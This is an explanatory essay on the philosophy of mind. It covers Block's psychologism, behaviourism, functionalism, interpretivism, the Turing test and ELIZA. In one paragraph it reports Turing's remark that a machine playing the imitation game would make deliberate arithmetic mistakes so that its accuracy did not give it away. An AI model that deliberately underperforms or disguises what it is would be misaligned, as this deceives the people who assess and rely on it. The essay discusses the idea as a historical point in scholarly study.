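# Psychologism and functionalism: whether internal processes or behaviour should ground attributions of mind and intelligence

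## What the dispute is about

Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes it true that something thinks or believes. Some hold that anything that behaves like an intelligent being, and would do so in any situation, is intelligent. Others hold that it also depends on how the behaviour comes about, so that two things could act alike in every situation and only one of them think. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its best-known form in 1950, when he proposed replacing "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a computer could answer an interrogator so well that the interrogator took it for a person. People still argue over what passing this test, known as the Turing test, would prove. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds three opinions about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Some people believe that the models have passed and infer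 that they show signs of thinking, some agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and some deny that they have passed. The second group accepts the test result but thinks intelligence requires something more.

### The chess player and the Martians

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two of the world's best grandmasters at once. Jones moves second on one board and first on the other. He waits for the opening move on the board where he moves second and plays it on the other board. He then copies the reply back to the first board and continues this way, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Jones found the trick in a comic book. Once we know his method, we stop thinking he is a genius, although his moves are the same. So how someone produces a performance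 seems to matter when we judge their intelligence.

Suppose we meet Martians whose behaviour nobody can tell from ours. We learn each other's languages, trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's films. Then the psychologists of both planets compare notes and find that the two species process information quite differently. Block likens the difference to a choice between engineering designs. One way to build a machine that draws inferences from English sentences is to store the sentences in English and write rules of inference for English. Another is to translate them first into an artificial language that displays their logical form, which makes the rules simpler but adds a translation step. Block says that even if Martians and humans differ in a whole series of such ways, we obviously should not conclude that the Martians do not think. He calls the contrary view "crude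 human chauvinism".

Neither example proves as much as it may seem to. Jones's moves look like a genius's only while he is playing two grandmasters. Against a single opponent, he would have no moves to relay. Someone who judges by behaviour can therefore explain the verdict that Jones is no genius without mentioning his method, because he would fail a test that nobody has yet set him. Block concludes from the story only that our ordinary concept of intelligence allows for misleading performances, and that a performance misleads to the degree that it echoes someone else's intelligence. To show that the inner process itself matters, he needs an example of something that would respond sensibly in every situation, without relaying anyone's responses, and still not think. He therefore invented a machine that converses by looking up replies stored in advance.

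The Martian case shows only that some internal differences are irrelevant, since both of the designs Block imagines are ways of reasoning. The British philosopher Michael Dummett had gone further. He held that if a Martian or a robot used language as we do, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of what its words mean just as justifiably as we credit a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block agrees that no single design is required, but he denies that this means every design will do.

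### Intelligence, belief, disposition

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, not a level of ability that ranks one person above another. Jones is intelligent in this sense however well or badly he plays chess. So is a man with a photographic memory who recites brilliant philosophical remarks that others wrote for him, provided that he wants to look clever and thinks memorising them will achieve this. Block also distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Pautz and Stoljar explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on Block's work, that he is willing to credit some artificial systems with intelligence and beliefs while doubting or denying that they have experiences.

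A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. It need not involve doubt or reflection, and most of a person's beliefs are mundane and out of mind at any given moment, such as the belief that they have a head or that there is a mug on the desk. Philosophers class belief with hope, fear and desire as a "propositional attitude", an attitude towards something that a sentence could express.

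Much of the argument depends on what a system would do as well as on what it does. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals, perhaps an infinite one, each of the form "if input i occurs, the system emits output o". For a capacity, each conditional also specifies the system's internal state, as in "if the system is in state s and input i occurs, it emits o". These states include motives and working limbs in a person, or intact fuses in a machine. A paralysed woman and a prisoner who has decided to play the fool both have the capacity to answer a question sensibly, but neither is disposed to do so. Block admits that the analysis is rough, since anyone who ascribes a capacity has something vaguer in mind than a long list of conditionals.

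### The positions

With these terms Block can say exactly what he is defending. Take two systems that match in everything they do, in all their dispositions and capacities, and in what these would have been had the inputs been different. Psychologism is the doctrine that such a pair could still differ in their information processing in a way that makes one of them fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. (In an older and unrelated use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) traces, the word stands for the view that logic belongs to psychology, a view that Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl attacked.)

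This definition allows that the Martians could be intelligent. It implies that at least one way of producing behaviour rules out intelligence, but not that all intelligent behaviour is produced in the same way.

Philosophical behaviourism is the view that having a mind, or being in a given mental state, consists in actual and potential behaviour. On this view, "Henry has a toothache" means something like "Henry is disposed, other things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw" (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism*, 2004). The philosopher Gilbert Ryle compared such dispositions to brittleness. He thought that when we call a glass brittle, we are reporting that it breaks easily, not naming a cause inside it. The behaviourism of the psychologists John Watson and B. F. Skinner was instead an empirical programme for explaining what people and animals do by their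 lawlike tendencies to respond to stimuli.

Interpretivism is the view that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour is best interpreted by ascribing beliefs to it. Its best-known defenders, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, ask whether a system's whole pattern of behaviour makes sense in light of a whole set of beliefs and desires. They do not try to translate each belief into its own set of behaviours, in the way that "Henry has a toothache" might be translated into "Henry tends to moan".

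Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a particular kind of mental state because of its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states. On a simple version, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause wincing, anxiety and the desire to be rid of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares mental states with hard drives. A hard drive can be made of plastic or steel and work by magnetism or by laser, and it is a hard drive because of what it does in a computer.

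Two terms of criticism recur throughout these debates, both popularized by Block in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). A criterion is liberal if it leads us to ascribe mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it leads us to deny mental states to things that have them. Functionalists called behaviourism liberal. They called the theory that mental states such as pain are identical to brain states chauvinist, because it excludes any creature that has a mind but no brain. To show that a criterion is liberal or chauvinist, one needs an independent view about which things have minds, and in this dispute that view usually comes from an intuition about an imaginary case.

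### What makes an attribution true, and how we can tell

The question "Does behaviour show that something thinks?" conflates two questions. A constitutive criterion states what makes an attribution of thought or belief true, while an evidential criterion states how we can find out whether it is true. Nearly everyone agrees that if a woman acts as though it is about to rain, this is good evidence that she believes it is. They disagree about whether her belief consists in being disposed to act this way in all relevant circumstances, or whether that disposition is only a sign of her belief.

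The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. We know almost nothing about what goes on inside his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Two readers may agree that he has this belief but disagree about why. One may think his behaviour makes it very probable that the right sort of thing is going on inside him, while the other may think the belief consists entirely in how he behaves and would behave.

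The Turing test has the same ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* distinguishes a behaviourist reading, on which thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, from an inductive reading, on which success is evidence that the machine imitates, or perhaps duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Block's argument targets the behaviourist reading. A look-up machine that passed would pose a different problem for the inductive reading, since it would show that success in the test can mislead, as good evidence sometimes does.

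Someone can therefore take an interest in a system's inner workings without accepting psychologism. Suppose a strict behaviourist talks to a program for an hour and then reads its code. An hour of conversation covers a tiny part of what people might say to the program, while a disposition covers all of it. From the code she may learn how the program would answer questions nobody has asked it, and whether its good answers so far were luck. She is studying the code to learn about behaviour. She could even be convinced that nothing without rich internal representations could ever behave like a person, and still hold that the representations matter only because they support the behaviour. Block thinks that even if we knew everything the system does, would do and could do, learning about its processing could still change our judgement of whether it is intelligent. The behaviourist denies this.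 Yet Block grants that we normally find out whether something is intelligent by assessing what outputs it can produce for what inputs.

The table sets out the constitutive claims only.

| Position | What makes the attribution true | Could two systems behave alike in every situation and differ in mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Actual and potential behaviour | No |
| Interpretivism | The behaviour makes best sense if one ascribes beliefs | No, if behaviour is all that the interpretation has to fit |
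| Functionalism | Internal states stand in the right causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another | Yes, if one system lacks states so related |
| Psychologism | In part, the processing behind the behaviour | Yes, if the processing in one system is of a kind that rules intelligence out |

### Two uses of "functionalism"

"Psychologism versus functionalism" is a misleading name for the dispute, because functionalists and defenders of psychologism give the same answer in the last column. Functionalists broke with behaviourists by appealing to internal states. A man who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry and thinks that umbrellas keep off water. Since no single belief produces a fixed set of behaviour on its own, functionalists concluded that a definition of belief has to mention other internal states. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block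 pointed out that a system might have every input-output relation that a behaviourist requires for a certain desire and yet lack internal states with the right causal relations to one another. A behaviourist would have to ascribe the desire to that system, but a functionalist could not.

By Block's standard, functionalism is psychologistic because it sets a condition on internal processing. Dennett suggested that one might keep the behavioural definition of intelligence and add only that the system must not rely on a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that any such amendment makes the definition psychologistic, because it too sets a condition on internal processing, though a minimal one.

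Block said that psychologism would comfort people who doubt functionalism because it would undermine one defence of functionalism. Critics describe a creature that has the functional organisation of a person but very strange insides, and some functionalists reply that internal differences are irrelevant to intelligence if they make no difference to actual or potential behaviour. If psychologism is true, that reply fails. But the reply is a behaviourist one, and functionalists can instead say that the creature thinks because its inner states are related as ours are. Block reasons in much the same way in a footnote about a robot that merely works through a description of someone's psychology. He denies that the robot thinks, on the ground that the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states. Pautz and Stoljar accordingly place him among the computationalists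 about intelligence, who hold that to be intelligent is to have a certain computational property, which brains, silicon chips and stranger things could all have. The kind of functionalism they count among the views his argument undermines is "input-output functionalism", on which a system's intelligence depends only on what it does with its inputs.

Some writers nevertheless group functionalism with behaviourism. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, describe psychologism as typically at odds with purely behaviourist or functionalist accounts of the mind. This grouping is partly explained by the standard definition of functionalism, on which the kind of a mental state does not depend on its "internal constitution". The phrase means what the state is made of, but readers can easily take it to mean anything internal. The two views also do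 resemble each other. Functionalists usually describe inputs and outputs in physical terms and define the states in between only by the roles they play, so their definitions, like a behaviourist's, refer to observable things only as inputs and outputs. One can even treat the view that belief is a disposition as a limiting case of functionalism, in which only a state's effects count, not its causes.

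"Functionalism" can mean a theory about inputs and outputs alone, or a theory about the causal organisation that connects them. Block's argument, if it works, refutes the input-output theory. His disagreement with those who care about causal organisation is about how much internal detail two systems must share to count as having the same mental state. The Martians show why this is hard to settle. They are organised as we are at a coarse level of description, since they look for cover when they believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, but they differ from us in which rules operate on which inner code. A functionalist who takes the defining roles of mental states from what everyone knows about the mind will count the Martians as believers, but one who takes those roles from the scientific psychology of human beings may have to leave them out.

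## The case for judging intelligence by behaviour

If we judge intelligence by behaviour, the Martians count as thinking because they act as we do, and we don't have to decide how much of our inner organisation they must share. Turing, Ryle and Dummett each also gave a positive argument for this view.

### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, refused to define "think" by common usage, because that would mean using an opinion poll to find out whether machines think, which he called absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, who are both out of sight, to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later writers usually describe a simpler version, in which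 a judge converses with a machine and a person and has to tell them apart. According to Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, Turing had sketched a restricted form of the test at the end of an earlier paper, *Intelligent Machinery*.

The typing matters because it separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, never having been able to write poetry), sets a chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate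 arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

Turing accepted that a machine might think and still lose the imitation game. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but added that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, takes this to mean that passing is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

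Turing's statements are more guarded than that. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of thinking machines without anyone contradicting them. He also predicted, without setting this as a pass mark, that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

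In his best-known argument, Turing answers the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on an extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another man thinks is to be that man. In practice nobody argues about this, and we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing suspected that Jefferson would rather accept the game as a test than hold the extreme view. Examiners already use a version of the game in oral examinations, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines examining a machine on its sonnet in this way. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers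 that this would not scan. It accepts that "a winter's day" would scan, but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A machine that merely played a recording of a sonnet could not answer such questions.

This is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but a weaker one to someone who only asks for good evidence. We also know that other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and a critic could say that this is why we extend the convention to them. Turing's argument shows that we rely on behaviour every day as evidence of thought, but not that thought consists in behaviour. He also observes that when somebody explains how a machine could do something impressive, people are seldom impressed, because they think that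 the method, which must be mechanical, "is really rather base". The critic should worry that some of our confidence that a given machine is mindless comes from this prejudice.

### Ryle and Dummett

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) denied that behaviour is evidence of something hidden. He attacked the idea that an act is intelligent because an inner mental act causes it, which he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He compared people who hold this idea to a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way these are organised. Ryle thought that when we describe someone's mind, we are similarly describing how the person conducts parts of a mostly public life.

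Even if we judge intelligence by behaviour, a single clever act does not make someone clever. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises, and a schoolboy may give the right answer to a multiplication problem by rote while thinking about cricket. Ryle gives the example of a soldier who hits the bull's-eye. To find out whether this was skill or luck, we watch his next shots, see how he does when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and listen to the advice he gives his neighbour. We look beyond the one shot to learn about the soldier's "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not to find a hidden event behind it. Ryle says outright that this is not an inquiry into causes.

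Not every reliable tendency counts as intelligence. Ryle distinguished habits, which we acquire by drill, from intelligent capacities, which we acquire by training. A recruit slopes arms the same way every time. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each foothold, avoids repeating mistakes and keeps any new trick that works, so each performance changes the next. Such capacities also show themselves in endlessly varied ways. A skater who insists that the ice will hold, but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls his children back from the middle, has doubts. Ryle thought that describing such a disposition fully would take an infinite series of conditional statements, so he is a poor example of a philosopher who wanted to translate each mental word into a list of behaviours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* quote his remark that thinking, like fencing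 and skating, is "a consortium of competences and skills".

Ryle had two arguments against looking for the inner causes of behaviour. The first is that it only moves the problem, because if an inner act makes an outward act intelligent, we still have to ask what makes the inner act intelligent. The second is that we don't understand one another by inferring hidden causes. We can infer from a railway signal to the lever that moved it because people can go into signal boxes and look. Nobody can go into another person's mind, and someone who reasons from his own case is like a man who has seen one signal box and draws conclusions about all the others. If understanding people meant guessing at hidden causes, no spectator would ever have understood a game of chess. Spectators who know the game do understand it, so understanding must be something else. Some critics say that we credit other people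 with minds because they are built like us, but Ryle thinks we never make that inference.

The argument from signal boxes works only against causes that nobody could inspect. Psychologism in Block's sense is about information processing, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* points out that the computational processes cognitive psychologists look for would be public and objective. The other argument is harder to answer. Anyone who thinks that the processing makes behaviour intelligent has to say what makes the processing intelligent, and it would be circular to say that it produces intelligent behaviour.

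Dummett's 1976 claim about the robot extends this way of thinking to language. He was willing to credit the robot with implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning, a systematic account of what the expressions of a language mean. Hardly any speaker could state such a theory. But Ryle had described a boy who learns chess by watching others and cannot recite a single rule. Ryle held that the boy still knows the rules, because he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats. If knowledge of a language is like this, it is hard to see why we should grant it to a human speaker and refuse it to a robot that does everything a speaker does. Dummett's standard is much higher than an hour of typed conversation, since his robot must behave in all the ways that are essential to a speaker. Block takes him to mean that internal processing matters only so far as it affects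 what a system does or would do. Dummett's wording, that we may credit the robot "with as much right", also allows a weaker reading, on which the robot's behaviour is as good a reason for the attribution as ours is.

### Why a judge cannot define intelligence

We need an exact statement of the view that behaviour is enough for intelligence before we can assess it. Block meant to refute this view, but he first improved it to avoid attacking an easy target.

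The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test, so the test cannot be wrong. It would be absurd to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed was intelligent but failed for an irrelevant reason. Block first repairs this by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass. A single result then becomes evidence and can mislead, just as a poor shot can hit the bull's-eye once.

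This still leaves the human judge in the definition. A judge might be too discerning and recognise a truly intelligent machine as a machine by its "machinish" style. We could ask the judge whether the machine is as intelligent as an average person, instead of whether it is a person. But then we would be defining intelligence by someone's opinion about intelligence, and the judge might still hold the machine's style against it.

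A judge might also be too easily fooled, and Block could cite a real program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, as an example. ELIZA, which Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitates a psychiatrist with a few tricks. It searches what you type for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it replies "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", so it can answer "You don't agree with me" with "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It stores sentences that contain "my" and brings them up again when your latest remark contains no key word. Otherwise, it picks a stock reply, such as "Who is the psychiatrist here?" One version takes only two hundred lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program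 in private.

In 1991 the Boston Computer Museum held a contest modelled on Turing's test, and five of the ten judges took a variant of ELIZA for a human. The rules gave each program a set topic, but the winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which made almost any reply acceptable. The rules also forbade trick questions. Block, who was a referee, admits that he and other referees did not enforce this ban, but this hardly mattered because most of the judges knew little about computers and could not think of a trick question. One judge accidentally made the program fail by typing "You're trying to make this difficult for me, aren't you?" It returned a garbled sentence that still ended in "aren't you", because its rules for swapping pronouns could not handle such endings. Variants of ELIZA won the next two contests as well.

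Block considers improving the test by requiring that the judge know something about computers and be good at thinking about thinking. But a behaviourist wants to define intelligence without mental terms, and this requirement uses one. The test would also count a machine as thinking if the people who are best at thinking about thinking believe that it does, and those people can be wrong. Their verdict would at most make it rational for us to agree with them.

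Anyone who sets out to probe ELIZA soon discovers that its behaviour is not good, so it is not evidence that good behaviour is insufficient for intelligence. ELIZA shows that a judge's verdict depends on how suspicious the judge is and how much the judge knows about machines, but whether something thinks cannot depend on either.

Block's next revision therefore removes the judge. If we could specify, without begging the question, what makes a series of replies sensible given the preceding remarks, we could define intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition covers every question anyone might ask, so it doesn't depend on someone thinking of clever ones. ELIZA doesn't meet it, because it would handle countless remarks badly, whether or not anyone ever makes them.

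Block thinks it very doubtful that anyone could define "sensible" in non-mental terms, as a behaviourist must, and he calls supposing otherwise an enormous concession. Our ordinary descriptions of behaviour are more mental than they look. The same movements might be a throw if they had one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if they had another. Turing avoided the problem by using a judge, who can recognise a sensible reply without defining one. Block grants the behaviourist a definition because he wants to know whether the view would fail even then.

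### Objections that work for pain and desire

By the time Block wrote, most philosophers thought that three objections had refuted behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach made the most influential one. Suppose a behaviourist says that wanting an ice cream cone is being disposed to take one when it is offered. A woman who wants a cone may still refuse it because she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or because she does not want to owe a favour. Her desire cannot be defined by behaviour alone, and neither can a belief about rain, because what a person does also depends on her other beliefs and desires.

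Hilary Putnam objected that mental states cause behaviour and that a cause can occur without its usual effects. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) compared pain with polio. Once scientists had traced polio to a virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had the disease. Putnam argued that this did not change the word's meaning, because "polio" had always meant whatever normally causes those symptoms. He then described a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain and hate it but have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, not to wince, scream or sweat. They will admit to being in agony, but in pleasant, well-modulated voices.

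A behaviourist could answer that the children of Putnam's imagined people still cry. So Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born fully acculturated, already speaking the language and sharing the ideology. If we converted one adult to our ways, he might begin to groan while telling us that his pains were no worse than before. It would be absurd to hold that we were justified in ascribing pain to his people only because this one convert had existed. Putnam's "super-super-spartans" suppress pain behaviour altogether, so they lack the dispositions that behaviourists had identified with pain. We can also imagine perfect pretenders, who have all these dispositions but feel no pain.

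The remaining objection is that a paralysed man can be in pain without being disposed to wince, and so could a brain kept alive in a vat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, behaviourists can reply that the man is disposed to move if he is able to, and they can list in physical terms what might disable him, such as a severed spinal cord or a dose of curare. This reply fails for the super-super-spartans because a conviction keeps them from showing pain, and a behaviourist who made an exception for it would be using one mental term to define another.

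These objections would also defeat a behavioural account of intelligence if being intelligent just meant having beliefs, desires and similar states that change one another in the right ways. Block finds this view of intelligence plausible, but a behaviourist can reject it and define intelligence directly as the ability to converse. Block concedes that it is odd to be a behaviourist about intelligence but not about belief. He adds that Dennett comes close to holding this position, and that computer scientists tend not to notice its oddness because they want machines that reason and solve problems, not machines that believe or feel. The difficulty still seems to me a serious one for the behaviourist.

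If "intelligence" means having thoughts, it is hard to see how something could be intelligent and believe nothing. Someone who defines intelligence in this sense by behaviour will probably also have to say, as interpretivists do, that the right behaviour is enough for belief.

### From dispositions to capacities

The standard objections to defining intelligence as a disposition to reply sensibly show that the disposition is not necessary, but they do not show that it is insufficient. A paralysed woman can lack the disposition and still think, and so might a machine programmed to believe that acting intelligently was against its interests. In the case of pain, the same groans can come from someone in pain who has ordinary preferences or from someone who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem to be in pain. Block tries the same substitution for intelligence, but an overwhelming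 desire to appear intelligent does not seem enough to make something with no intelligence reply sensibly to everything. The objections therefore leave open whether the disposition is sufficient, which matters because behaviourists mostly tried to give sufficient conditions for applying mental words, and Turing needed only a sufficient condition.

Block's last revision deals with the other half of the problem by replacing "disposition" with "capacity". On the resulting view, which he calls the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence, to be intelligent is to have the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Paralysed people, brains in vats and people who feign stupidity all keep this capacity. So does a person in the kind of case Chisholm and Geach raise, whose other beliefs and desires stop her from answering.

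A strict behaviourist may object that the repair concedes too much, because capacities involve internal states. Block answers that these states can be described in physiological or functional terms, rather than as beliefs or desires. He adds that if he is conceding too much to behaviourism, this helps his argument, because he intends to show that even this version fails.

It is also unclear which internal changes should count. Block notes that if a capacity were whatever a thing could do after any possible alteration, Jimmy Carter would have the capacity to bear children, since in some possible world surgeons have given him a womb. We have to hold most of the system fixed and vary only things like its motives and muscles, which requires knowing which parts are which. In his later chapter, Block says that behaviourists cannot use the related notion of competence, or idealised performance,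 because it requires distinguishing the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation. The same problem seems to arise for capacities, although in 1981 he was willing to let behaviourists appeal to them.

### The perfect pretender

The neo-Turing Test conception now rests on the claim that nothing could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. This is the best argument for judging intelligence by behaviour, and it depends on a real difference between intelligence and pain. An actor can play a man in agony without being in pain, because he only needs to know how people in agony behave, and knowing this is not painful. But to play an intelligent person in an open-ended conversation, he has to find intelligent replies to remarks he hasn't prepared for, and if he can always do that, he is intelligent himself.

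Block specifies how good the pretence must be. He asks whether any combination of mental states that leaves out intelligence could produce a "lawful and thoroughgoing disposition to act intelligently". A drunkard who stumbles on the one winning move at chess does not have a lawful disposition to play well, because he would not find the move again. ELIZA's disposition is lawful enough, but it is not thoroughgoing, because it fails as soon as the conversation takes an unusual turn.

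In Turing's original game, a man pretends to be a woman. However well he plays, he does not become one, because being a woman consists in something other than giving a woman's answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to sort theories of mind by what they would add to intelligent-seeming behaviour to make it intelligent. Dualists would add conscious experience, those who identify mind with brain would add the right physical processes, and cognitivists would add the right computations. Behaviourists would add nothing and accept "whatever works". The impossibility of a perfect pretender would explain why thinking, unlike being a woman, requires nothing beyond the right behaviour.

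A pretender wants to deceive someone and works out how to do it, so anything that literally pretends already has thoughts. This argument does not cover things that have no thoughts or desires and only seem to pretend. It also leaves open whether "intelligent" is a word like "brittle", which describes how a thing would behave, or a word like "polio", which names whatever normally causes the symptoms. To refute the neo-Turing Test conception, Block needed something that could reply sensibly to every remark but had no mind with which to pretend, so he designed his look-up machine.

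## Belief as the best interpretation of behaviour

Behaviourists have trouble accounting for a woman who refuses an ice cream cone because she takes it for a tube of axle grease. But someone who is just trying to understand her can conclude that she wants ice cream and is wrong about the cone, because this makes sense of her refusal and everything else she does. Interpretivists take this ordinary way of understanding people as their guide to what belief is.

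### Dennett's intentional stance

Suppose you want to predict a chess computer's next move. You could study its circuits and apply the laws of physics, or study its program and assume it will work as designed. Daniel Dennett calls these the physical stance and the design stance. The philosopher Alex Byrne explains in *Interpretivism* that neither is much use in practice, because such machines are too complicated. It is easier to treat the computer as an intelligent opponent, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

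The procedure starts by assuming that the system is rational. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. You then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. With the chess computer, you assume that it wants to win and knows the position, and you look for the best move. When a prediction fails, you can revise the beliefs you ascribed. For example, if a professor says something surprising while her keys are in plain view, we conclude that she has not seen the keys. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) takes this example from one of his critics.

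In an earlier paper, "True Believers", Dennett turned this method of prediction into an account of belief. He claimed that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the method reliably predicts, and that to hold a particular belief is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes it.

This definition may seem too broad, since we could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to. Dennett replies that this adds nothing to what we already know from the physical stance, and that one successful prediction counts for little. With people, the intentional stance lets us make as many predictions as we like, most of them far more accurate than chance. We generate them from the single assumption of rationality, without having to memorise thousands of psychological laws.

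Dennett thinks beliefs are more than a convenient fiction because they pick out real patterns in behaviour that someone who ignored beliefs would miss. Beings who could calculate the path of every particle could predict how each person in a building will move when a fire alarm rings, without mentioning beliefs. They would also notice that people who move in very different ways, by stairs, ladders and windows, all end up outside, but Dennett thinks they could not explain this regularity without taking the intentional stance. He grants that one could in principle replace any prediction about beliefs with an immensely long list of physical conditions, but one could do the same for "herbivore", and nobody concludes from this that herbivores don't exist.

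This is a good reply to someone who thinks that talk of belief describes nothing, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the patterns are real because stored representations in the head cause them. The second person can agree that the intentional stance works but deny that having a belief consists in fitting the pattern.

People are also not fully rational. Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who hears in France that "Londres" is pretty, later moves to an ugly part of London, and never realises that it is the same city. He says in French that the city is pretty and in English that it is not. Dennett thinks that we know exactly what state Pierre is in and only lack a way to sum it up in a tidy list of beliefs. Since talk of beliefs is an idealisation, we should expect it to break down in such cases. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, adds the difficulty that people follow many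 different standards when they ascribe beliefs to one another. If he is right, interpretivists must either stop treating such standards as part of what belief is or accept that the relevant standards change with the context.

### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson's interpreter starts with less information than Dennett's. She is interpreting speakers of a language that nobody has translated. She observes that they say "es regnet" when it is raining, and she may be able to tell which sentences they hold true, but she does not know what any sentence means. She needs some idea of what they believe to work out what they mean, and vice versa. She therefore assumes that they are mostly right about their surroundings and works out both together. Davidson held that an interpreter with all the evidence could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes.

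Byrne objects with the example of a man walking alone through a forest, thinking about philosophy. He glimpses a motionless rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of having seen it, and forgets it by the end of the walk. When he sees it, he definitely believes there is a rabbit ahead. But an interpreter who filmed his every movement would see exactly what she would have seen if he had missed the rabbit. If he met a rabbit hunter a moment later, he would mention it. So the interpreter needs to know what he would have done as well as what he did, and no anthropologist knows all such facts.

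Byrne uses the example against the claim that an ideal interpreter could discover everything we believe. He says he is not attacking the view that facts about the mind depend on dispositions to behave. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, replies that interpretivists need not claim that beliefs are always discoverable. In his version, a person is a believer only in relation to some way of interpreting them, whether or not anyone could find out everything they believe. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, a doctoral thesis that defends interpretivism, still ties belief to evidence, but for her it is enough that there would be good evidence of the belief in at least one suitable situation, even if that situation never arises. Meeting the hunter is presumably such a situation, so the walker's belief counts. But it counts because of something he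 was disposed to do, and one may wonder why we still need the interpreter.

### Schwitzgebel's profile of dispositions

On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, which does not require an interpreter, to believe something is to match, closely enough and in the right respects, a stereotype made up of dispositions. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, these include dispositions to behave, to have certain experiences and to think certain things. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who reject the account in *Against dispositionalism* (2017), illustrate it with the belief that there is bourbon in the cabinet. Someone who believes this will tend to go to the cabinet when she wants to make a Manhattan, and to feel disappointed if she finds rye there.

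This view counts feelings as well as behaviour, so it is not behaviourism. Two people who would behave identically in every situation could still differ in how well they fit the stereotype, because they could feel differently.

A person can fit a stereotype more or less closely, so Schwitzgebel expects many cases in between believing and not believing. He describes a mother who says her son does not smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she is likely to tell her therapist that she is worried. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all these dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

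This leaves the question of which dispositions belong in a given stereotype. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that the account has no principled way of its own to tell one belief from another. It could borrow one from interpretivism or from a theory of the mind's inner workings, but if it relied on a theory of inner workings, it would no longer be an alternative to such theories.

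### What must be inside the head

Dennett and Davidson both think that an interpreter can attribute beliefs without examining the subject's brain. Dennett nevertheless says that a brain filled with sawdust or jello could not sustain beliefs, because a believer needs an internal structure with parts that can change state when it learns something. He says that if he met a plausible believer without any such structure, his whole theory of mind would have collapsed, and what to call it would be a minor question by comparison.

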